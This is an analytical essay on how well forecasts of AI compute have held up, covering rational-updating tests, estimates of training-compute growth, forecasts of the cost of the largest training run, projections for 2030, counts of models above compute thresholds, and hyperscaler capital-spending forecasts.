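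That reasoning also applies to a mean forecast of any quantity that cannot fall below zero, such as spending. If OpenAI's 2025 figure of $150 billion for its computing costs through 2030 had been an honest mean forecast, the company should have seen at most a one-in-four chance that the figure would later rise to $600 billion. One such rise is far too little evidence to prove bias, even if the two figures are fully comparable. Several such rises with independent causes would be much stronger evidence.

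Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that developers would build sufficiently advanced systems by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems exist. He realised he would be more worried than that when he actually faced such a system, and soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks his earlier number was too low, and that people should correct such errors at once, even if the size of the change makes their past selves look irrational.

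A compute forecaster can make the same check. Suppose the current forecast is 40 GW, and the forecaster is 90% sure that companies will announce larger budgets next quarter. If that news would raise the forecast to 50 GW, disappointing news would have to lower it to minus 50 GW for the probability-weighted average to stay at 40 GW. Since capacity cannot be negative, at least one of these numbers is wrong. The forecaster may also have misjudged how they will react to the news. Carlsmith's example is people with a fear of flying, who know they will overestimate the danger once on the plane and should not raise their estimate in advance.

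Foreseeable revisions usually move towards the outcome the forecaster already thinks is more likely. Lewis's example is a forecaster who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. The next piece of news will probably favour Macron and might raise the probability to 63%, while bad news would reduce it to 54%. These revisions average out to zero if good news is twice as likely as bad.

Carlsmith describes an exception that came from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat has an 80% chance of reaching a waterfall, and 10% of waterfalls are deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign a mile ahead. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, although they will most likely survive. The same can happen to a compute forecast when the main uncertainty is whether a project will go ahead. For example, the forecast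 cost of an overrun rises when the developer approves the project and falls again if construction goes well.

Readers of Carlsmith's essay added cases in which the drift comes from how a question is set up. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year until 2050 and zero afterwards, the probability that one ever happens falls with each year that passes without one. If AI progress may stall before AI becomes dangerous, the probability of catastrophe rises with each year that progress continues. Another reader cited Farmer and colleagues' work on interest rates and argued that predictable revisions are a normal result of learning about something that changes slowly.

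Yudkowsky, who had set out the no-drift rule, was harsher on forecasters who drift. In a complaint about Metaculus that Lewis quotes, he described watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner would have reached years before. Lewis replies that being ahead of the consensus is poor evidence of skill. He imagines ten events that a well-calibrated consensus puts at 90%, of which nine happen. Somebody who says 99% each time will see the consensus move their way nine times. But they will have a worse Brier score, which penalises squared errors, at 0.196 against 0.180 for the consensus. By the same reasoning, a bold forecaster of AI compute can look prescient through a run of rises and still be overconfident.

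A reader replying to Carlsmith gives an example of a failed extrapolation. In 2018 OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Extending that trend implied training runs costing about $1 trillion by 2025, and some people concluded that AI progress would soon stall for lack of money. The reader now estimates that the doubling time was actually roughly 6–10 months, so anyone who had forecast from the 2018 trend would have had to keep lowering the forecast.

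Another commenter, replying to Lewis, defends part of Yudkowsky's complaint, arguing that slow updating is a common mistake. The commenter guesses that predictable drift is about twice as likely from sluggish forecasters as from good ones, but admits the figure is invented. If it were right, a reader who started at even odds should be 67% confident that a forecaster is sluggish after seeing such drift. Calibration is a better test. Events that a forecaster puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether 80% was the first estimate or the fifth. If the first estimates are well calibrated but events happen more often than the later estimates imply, the forecaster is updating too slowly. Checking this requires many resolved questions, and no forecasts for 2030 have resolved yet.

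### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test of rational updating that works without knowing what information a forecaster received. People who keep changing their minds should become more certain as a result. For a probability π, the test measures uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in π. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

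The equality follows from the no-drift rule. If a belief moves from π to π′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

Since π′ equals π on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

For example, the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If the first coin is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

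A steady climb can pass this test. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins only by getting through the campaign without a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, the probability of winning is 12.5%. If no gaffe occurs, it rises to 25%, 50% and then 100%. With many days left and a tiny risk each day, the probability can rise from 50% to 100% in steps so small that total movement is close to zero. A rational observer would see that smooth climb half the time, so no single series of small rises can prove irrationality. Large swings back and forth are much rarer. A rational observer who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, roughly 13 swings between 30% and 70%.

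Most compute forecasts are quantities, and for these Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be likely if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. A tester therefore also needs to know the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose a mean forecast of 40 GW has a standard deviation of 5 GW. The squared revisions up to the target date should total 25 on average. A single revision of 10 GW adds 100, so it would be surprisingly large. With a standard deviation of 20 GW, the expected total is 400 and the same revision is unremarkable. This test is impossible when forecasters publish one number without a range.

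Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one particular outcome. Their test cannot detect bias in a move that starts at 50%. If forecasters always moved from 50% to 75%, they would be biased, but the test would miss it because movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 1/16 each time. Pooling many series makes the test more powerful, but the series must be independent, and forecasts along the AI supply chain are not.

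Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events in 2011–2014. Their beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which suggests overreaction, whereas Nordhaus had found that forecasters revised too slowly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) could reconcile these findings. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to a rumoured contract and underreact to a full year of chip deliveries, and will have to keep revising in the same direction as they gradually account for those deliveries.

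## Forecasts of training compute

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 5× a year. Much of this downward revision, the best known in the field, came from measuring different models over a different period. Some forecasts of the largest run's cost have been too high and others too low.

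### From 3.4 months to six

OpenAI's series started in 2012 and ended in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Later models fell behind the trend, and in 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov argued that it no longer held. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At OpenAI's growth rate of 11.5-fold a year, the largest training run would have reached about 8 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the extrapolation would have been about 160 times too high.

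In 2022 Lohn and Musser, at the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, forecast that growth in training compute would slow. They thought better chips and algorithms were unlikely to fully offset the slowdown, and expected researchers to turn to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which made great progress on an old problem in biology without record amounts of compute. Growth did stay well below OpenAI's rate, but developers kept scaling up. The compute trend among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

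The estimate that replaced OpenAI's came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), which found that training compute for "notable" models grew about 4× a year from 2010 to 2022, doubling every six months. A model is notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised benchmark or has more than 1,000 citations. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and got 4.1× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7–4.6×. For the period since February 2022 alone, it found 4.4×, but with an interval of 1.5–11.8×. Two years of new models provided far too little data to show whether the trend had changed.

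### Which models count as the frontier

Many notable models are small, so forecasts of the largest training run need a narrower group. In 2024 Epoch AI redefined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, which gave noticeably faster growth than its 2022 definition. Using the top five or the top twenty instead makes little difference to the growth estimate, which depends much more on the starting year, the type of model and two unusual systems. In the table, the first row is OpenAI's estimate and the others are Epoch AI's from 2024.

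| Models measured | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months | 200,000× |
| Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 1,200× |
| Ten largest | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | 4,200× |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 1,300× |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 390× |
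| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | 77,000× |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months | 3,100× |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used exceptional amounts of compute for 2017, mostly to simulate the games they learned from. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. This probably helps explain why OpenAI, whose data ended with AlphaGo Zero, found a doubling time of only 3.4 months. Epoch AI excludes both systems because they are not typical of modern machine learning. Excluding them more than triples the compute projected five years ahead from the trend since 2018.

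Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 even when the two systems are excluded. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

Language models show a similar pattern a little later. Their training compute started far below that of the largest models in other fields and caught up around mid-2020, so its growth of 9.5× a year includes a one-time catch-up. After that, growth among the ten largest fell to about 5× a year, with an interval of 3.1× to 7.3×.

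Epoch AI checked its estimate of 4–5× annual growth by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4× a year, the largest run would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. At 5×, the figures are 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall between these projections. But both models were in the data used to estimate the growth rates, so this was a weak test. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found annual growth of 3.2× for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. At those rates, the largest run in December 2023 would have used between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

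The latest estimate is that training compute for the five largest language models at each date has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4–6×. The closest match in the 2024 analysis, which covered the ten largest language models since mid-2020, was 5.0× a year. The like-for-like revision is therefore about zero, although the latest estimate is slightly higher than the earlier 4–5×.

All these definitions of the frontier rank models by compute. Ranking them by performance gives much slower growth in training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is growth of at most about 1.6× a year. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their competitors. Anyone who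 uses 5× a year to forecast AI capabilities is therefore assuming that the best models are also those trained with the most compute.

### What the largest run would cost

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Her conservative figure was $300 million. She used the $1 billion figure in a model of when developers could afford enough compute to train AI that would transform the economy. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra chose it because it was consistent with the growth in OpenAI's 2018 post and companies such as Google could afford it. Cotra also thought that the largest run at any time was probably unpublished.

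Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a similar question. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions. About 31 superforecasters answered the question on spending, and their median forecast for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. On the compute questions, the experts' forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by around a factor of ten, but only 14–21 experts answered, including five or six who specialised in AI.

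The forecasters worked in teams that exchanged arguments in writing. Those who expected low spending argued that:

- training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years;
- large companies were cutting costs;
- a shortage of text would keep language models small;
- cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset growth in model size.

Forecasters who expected higher spending pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money AI would earn. They usually started from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects and assumed that spending would quickly rise towards those levels. Those who expected lower spending usually multiplied the current cost by a modest factor.

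Metaculus' question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million for 2024. The superforecasters' median was about a fifth of that. Metaculus forecasters had a median of $128 million, with half their probability between $60 million and $214 million, but they could update until the question closed and may have known about models that the tournament's participants did not. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, but did not announce it until March 2023.

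Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was for 2025, so comparing it with the Metaculus figure for 2024 requires adjusting for a year's growth in training spending. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that growth at 2.4× a year, and Epoch AI's current estimate is 3.5×. At those rates, her forecast is equivalent to $290–420 million in 2024, which is 1.6 to 2.3 times the Metaculus figure. Her forecast was too high, but by a much smaller factor than the superforecasters' was too low. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, half of what Cotra assumed, although a more expensive run may have been kept secret.

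Cotra's forecast would have looked much worse in 2022. She had thought it quite likely that a training run would cost at least $80 million by the end of 2021, but the tournament's teams believed that costs were still about $10 million at that point. In August 2022 she called a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely than before, because technology companies had lost so much market value. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, this revision was in the right direction.

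The superforecasters' median long-range forecasts implied that spending on the most expensive training run would double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, reaching about $300 million in 2050. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is right, a single run passed that level less than three years after the tournament ended.

Forecasts on the tournament's two other compute questions were also too cautious. Superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate was already above their 90% interval. Some teams had started from old prices, so they unknowingly forecast chips more expensive than those already on sale. Superforecasters also expected the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, while Epoch AI's estimate from past data was 0.75 years. Many of the same people made the forecasts in the same months,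 during a slump in technology shares, so the three misses are not independent pieces of evidence of bias.

Hadshar had already concluded in 2023 that the $35 million figure was too low, by comparing it with Epoch AI's estimate for an existing model. That comparison did not formally resolve the forecast, and the Metaculus result resolves a separate question. But the gap is fivefold, so small differences in wording are unlikely to change that conclusion.

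### The projection for 2030

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The researchers estimated how large a run each of several constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
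| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100e | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between successive computing steps | | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The researchers expected power to be the first constraint on training runs. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

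The figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is an estimate of the largest training run developers could carry out by 2030 if they chose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The analysis did not consider whether they would, so a smaller largest run in 2030 would not prove the estimate wrong. Later work has added several reasons to expect a smaller run.

**Run length.** Training runs have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that they should stop growing at around nine months. A developer with a fixed release date can perform more operations by starting training earlier, but must then use older chips and algorithms. If training starts T years before release, and chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of e^r a year, the useful compute is proportional to T × e^(−rT), which peaks at T = 1/r. Epoch AI's central estimates are 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35×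 for chips, which give r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and T = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On the current trend, training runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changes, growth in training compute will then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. The feasibility estimate already allows for the limit, because it assumes runs three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about seven months.

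Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors will want to see returns from one stage before funding the next, so longer lead times slow the growth of compute. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than 2030. Training runs could still grow 5× a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of their compute to them.

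The slowdown has not yet appeared in developers' spending. The 2025 analysis assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2× a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. This is weak evidence against the argument, because much of that spending pays for projects that began before the waits became long. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, so lead times can be much shorter than usual.

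**Data.** Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) × the number of training tokens. Forecasters long assumed that about 20 tokens per parameter was best. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token may need 240. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Applied to Epoch AI's range for available data, the higher ratio lowers the largest possible run to between 4 × 10^27 and 1 × 10^31 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is still within that range, but it would need about 2.8 quadrillion tokens and so would depend on repeated text, images, video or data generated by other models.

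A change in training methods can break a trend in compute. Each main GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had continued the pattern. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast body of text. Post-training then improves its answers, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good ones. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of a run falls from $202 million to $22 million.

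Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months, and further growth would require much larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but on 22 September Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. The prediction could still be right, because Astra's run could be larger than GPT-4.5's but smaller than Grok 4's, or larger than both but undisclosed.

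If the largest training run had kept growing 4–5× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3–4.5 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Outside estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, an Anthropic model. This assumes three months of training at 40% of the top speed of chips drawing 300 megawatts in late 2025, which could perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 and expects 2 × 10^28 in 2028, or growth of 3.9× a year.

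To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest training run has to grow about 3.5× a year for four years if a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP already exists, or 4.5× a year if Grok 4 is still the largest. On the first assumption, the projection is still achievable even if training runs stop getting longer, but with almost no margin.

### How many models will pass a threshold

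Regulators who set compute thresholds also need to know how many models will exceed them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute used for AI. They averaged two annual growth rates, 6.3× from past training compute and 3.4× from a forecast of chip supply and use. They gave the lower rate three times the weight of the higher, which produced about 4.1×. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model each year accounts for between 5% and 50% of that training compute, and smaller models share the rest in line with past patterns.

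Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead, projecting investment in it, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. It then estimates how many notable models will appear each year and uses the historical distribution to estimate how far their compute falls below the largest run's. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6× a year and requires a $200 billion cluster by 2030. An earlier draft put the cluster at about $300 billion, but the researchers lowered the figure because the total power demand looked unreasonably high.

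Both projections count the models released so far that used more than 10^26 FLOP:

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 | 27–81 | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | |
| 2029 | | | over 200 |

The medians start close together, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. This is probably partly because Kumar and Manning reduce the share of compute that goes to training in 2027, while Epoch AI's median scenario extends the growth of the largest run. Epoch AI's range is also wide. By the start of 2027 it runs from about 10 models in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one, and by 2030 from 61 to 528.

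Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside their 90% intervals. This was a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017–2023, which includes the test years. In four cases, both the count and the whole interval were zero. Many of the other counts overlap, because an AI model above one compute threshold is also above every lower one. For 2024, their median forecast was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI's database had 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. Epoch AI reports that its own approach was fairly effective in back-tests, even five years ahead.

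The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. By April 2025 there were two such models, and about 30 above 10^25 FLOP. These early counts are compatible with both projections, but they come from the same database that both teams used to make their projections. If the database misses models, the error will affect both the forecasts and the counts used to check them.

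### Outcomes that nobody publishes

Scoring these forecasts requires knowing the training compute of recent models, which developers rarely disclose. Epoch AI's *AI models* database labels each estimate by its uncertainty. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction.

Some estimates in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* rest on little evidence. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For the larger Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI used the likely size of smaller Claude models to estimate 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Whether Opus 4 counts as a model above 10^26 FLOP depends on that guess, and a few cases like this could decide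 whether the actual number for 2025 was closer to Kumar and Manning's 7 or Epoch AI's 10.

Secrecy can also create an apparent trend. The number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to gaps in its data, which exist partly because leading developers now publish less about training. A forecaster who counts only models with known compute may conclude that projections were too high when developers have just stopped reporting. Epoch AI also acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025, so its estimate that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 would be slow to reflect a recent slowdown or acceleration.

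Even with full disclosure, forecasters would have to decide what counts as training compute. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers, which is the same kind of computation as serving users. In 2024 Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Zero from its trend partly because most of that model's compute had gone into generating games to learn from. Language models now do much of their learning in a similar way, so excluding that compute has become harder to justify. A large model may also generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

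GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecast that "OpenAI's next model will use more compute" would therefore probably have been wrong if it counted only the final run, but right if it counted all development. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of all the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Those totals don't depend on where a training run ends, but they can't be used to resolve older forecasts about the size or cost of a single run.

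## Forecasts of capital spending and chip supply

In August 2025, financial analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend $402 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Nguyen and Bary's *A $400 billion bonanza*. By October 2026, the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion. Forecasts of capital spending are easier to check than forecasts of training compute, because companies report their capital spending every quarter but developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model.

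### Four companies, 2024 to 2027

The table covers only those four companies. The forecasts for 2024 and 2027 and the results for past years come from Kindig's *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (2026). Kindig runs an investment research firm and owned shares in Nvidia and the memory maker Micron, which both gain when this spending rises. Her result for 2024 agrees with the one implied by Fitzgerald's quarterly totals.

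| Year of spending | Date of forecast | Analysts' forecast | Result or latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Early estimates | About $200 billion | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | August 2025 | $350 billion | About $410 billion |
| 2026 | August 2025 | $402 billion | $720–740 billion (guidance, October 2026) |
| 2027 | August 2026 | $935 billion | |

The forecast for 2025 was $60 billion too low even though it was made almost eight months into the year. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since some totals include finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, and others do not. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews*, puts 2025 spending at only $379 billion for a group of hyperscalers that she does not list.

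Most of the error for 2026 came from analysts' assumed growth rate. Their August 2025 figures implied growth of 15% in 2026, though growth had been 62% in 2024 and would reach 64% in 2025. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20%, and that actual growth exceeded 50% both times. In December 2025 analysts still expected growth to slow from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

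Some analysts recognised the problem at the time. In August 2025, Roth Capital Partners called the estimate for 2026 conservative because it implied a rise in spending of only about $50 billion. Spending had risen by $81 billion in 2024, and analysts expected it to rise by $115 billion in 2025. The information needed to question the consensus was therefore public, although Roth did not predict anything close to $700 billion.

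Goldman Sachs tracks analysts' consensus for a group it calls AI hyperscalers. The published summaries do not list the companies, so these figures need a separate table. The early vintages and the last one for 2025 are from Kindig, who used Goldman Sachs data, and the two for early 2026 are from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*.

| Date of consensus | Spending in 2025 | Spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $253 billion | $284 billion |
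| Early 2025 | $280 billion | |
| October 2025, before quarterly results | | $465 billion |
| November–December 2025 | $394 billion | $527 billion |
| Early 2026, before quarterly results | | $540 billion |
| Early 2026, after quarterly results | | $667 billion |
| Later in 2026 | | About $800 billion |

The estimate for 2026 rose at every date and almost tripled overall. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, Barton reports that a later 2025 consensus of $518 billion was 65% above the estimate from the beginning of that year, which must have been about $314 billion. Kindig calculates that guidance for 2026 was 158% higher than forecasts made two years earlier, but the exact percentage is uncertain because she compares four named companies with Goldman Sachs's group.

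Hyperscaler capex is also an imperfect measure of AI investment. Goldman Sachs notes that it leaves out private companies and companies outside the United States, and includes spending unrelated to AI. After adjusting for these differences, the bank estimated worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion, including $581 billion in the United States.

### Why guidance for 2026 rose

Fitzgerald recorded the four companies' guidance after each round of quarterly results. The table shows it in billions of dollars, with the last row adjusted to remove the effect of a change in Microsoft's accounting.

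| | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | Over 640 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |
| Total with April's treatment of leases | | 695–725 | 735–760 | 735–755 |

The often-quoted plan of $725 billion is the top of April's range, which had a midpoint of $710 billion. The total rose by roughly $65 billion between January and April, and about $50 billion of that came from replacing January's estimate for Microsoft with the company's own guidance of $190 billion.

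In July, Microsoft began to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. As a result, more of its leases will count as operating leases, which capex excludes. The company lowered its guidance by $15 billion for this reason alone and said its investment plans had not changed. Comparing the published totals therefore understates that quarter's increase.

With Microsoft's leases treated as before, the midpoint rose by about $38 billion between April and July. Amazon attributed its $20 billion share of the increase to the higher cost of memory chips, while Alphabet attributed its $15 billion mainly to faster delivery of new capacity. More than half of the increase therefore reflected higher prices. InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026) reports that Meta had also attributed most of its April increase to component costs, especially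 memory. A forecaster who converted these revisions into chip numbers at the old prices would have raised the compute forecast too much.

The biggest surprise came in early February, when Alphabet, Amazon and Meta published their first guidance for 2026. The midpoints added up to $505 billion, 36% more than the $371 billion that analysts had expected. The research firm CreditSights, whose estimate covers five companies, including these three and Oracle, had raised it only from about $600 billion in November to $620 billion in January, but raised it to $750 billion in February (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026, *Raising Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*). Goldman Sachs's consensus rose by $127 billion over the same results season. These increases all had the same cause, so they count as only one piece of evidence that forecasts were too low.

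Totals can differ widely even for the same companies in the same month. Buchbinder, in *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*, put the five companies' 2026 spending at just over $600 billion that February, about $150 billion less than CreditSights. He used fiscal years, and Microsoft's ends in June, so his total included the company's spending from the second half of 2025 instead of its higher spending in the second half of 2026. The consensus of $622 billion that Otto reported in April is lower than February's $667 billion, but it is not necessarily a cut, because the two figures come from different data providers and may cover different groups of companies.

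The research firm TrendForce covers nine companies: the five plus the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In May 2026 it raised its forecast of growth in their 2026 capital spending from 61% to 79%, or about $830 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026). By October it expected growth of 106%, to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Both dollar figures imply 2025 spending of about $464 billion, so TrendForce seems to have kept the same definition and starting data. If the 61% forecast also used them, it came to about $747 billion.

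TrendForce raised its capital spending forecast for nine companies by $127 billion between May and October, but the midpoint of the four largest companies' guidance rose by only $20–35 billion, depending on how Microsoft's leases are counted. Either the other five companies' plans grew by much more than that, or TrendForce now expects the four largest to spend more than their guidance.

### Estimates for 2027 and later

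By August 2026, analysts had raised their estimates of hyperscalers' 2027 capex by an average of 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. This comes from a Barron's analysis reprinted in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*. The increases were 266% for Alphabet (from $82 billion to $301 billion), 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft.

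The 183% is a simple average of these five percentages, so it gives Oracle as much weight as Amazon. Combining the percentages with the spending levels in Kindig's data gives an increase of about 155% for the other four companies' total. Both figures measure how much analysts have raised their estimates for a year that has not begun, and those estimates may prove too high.

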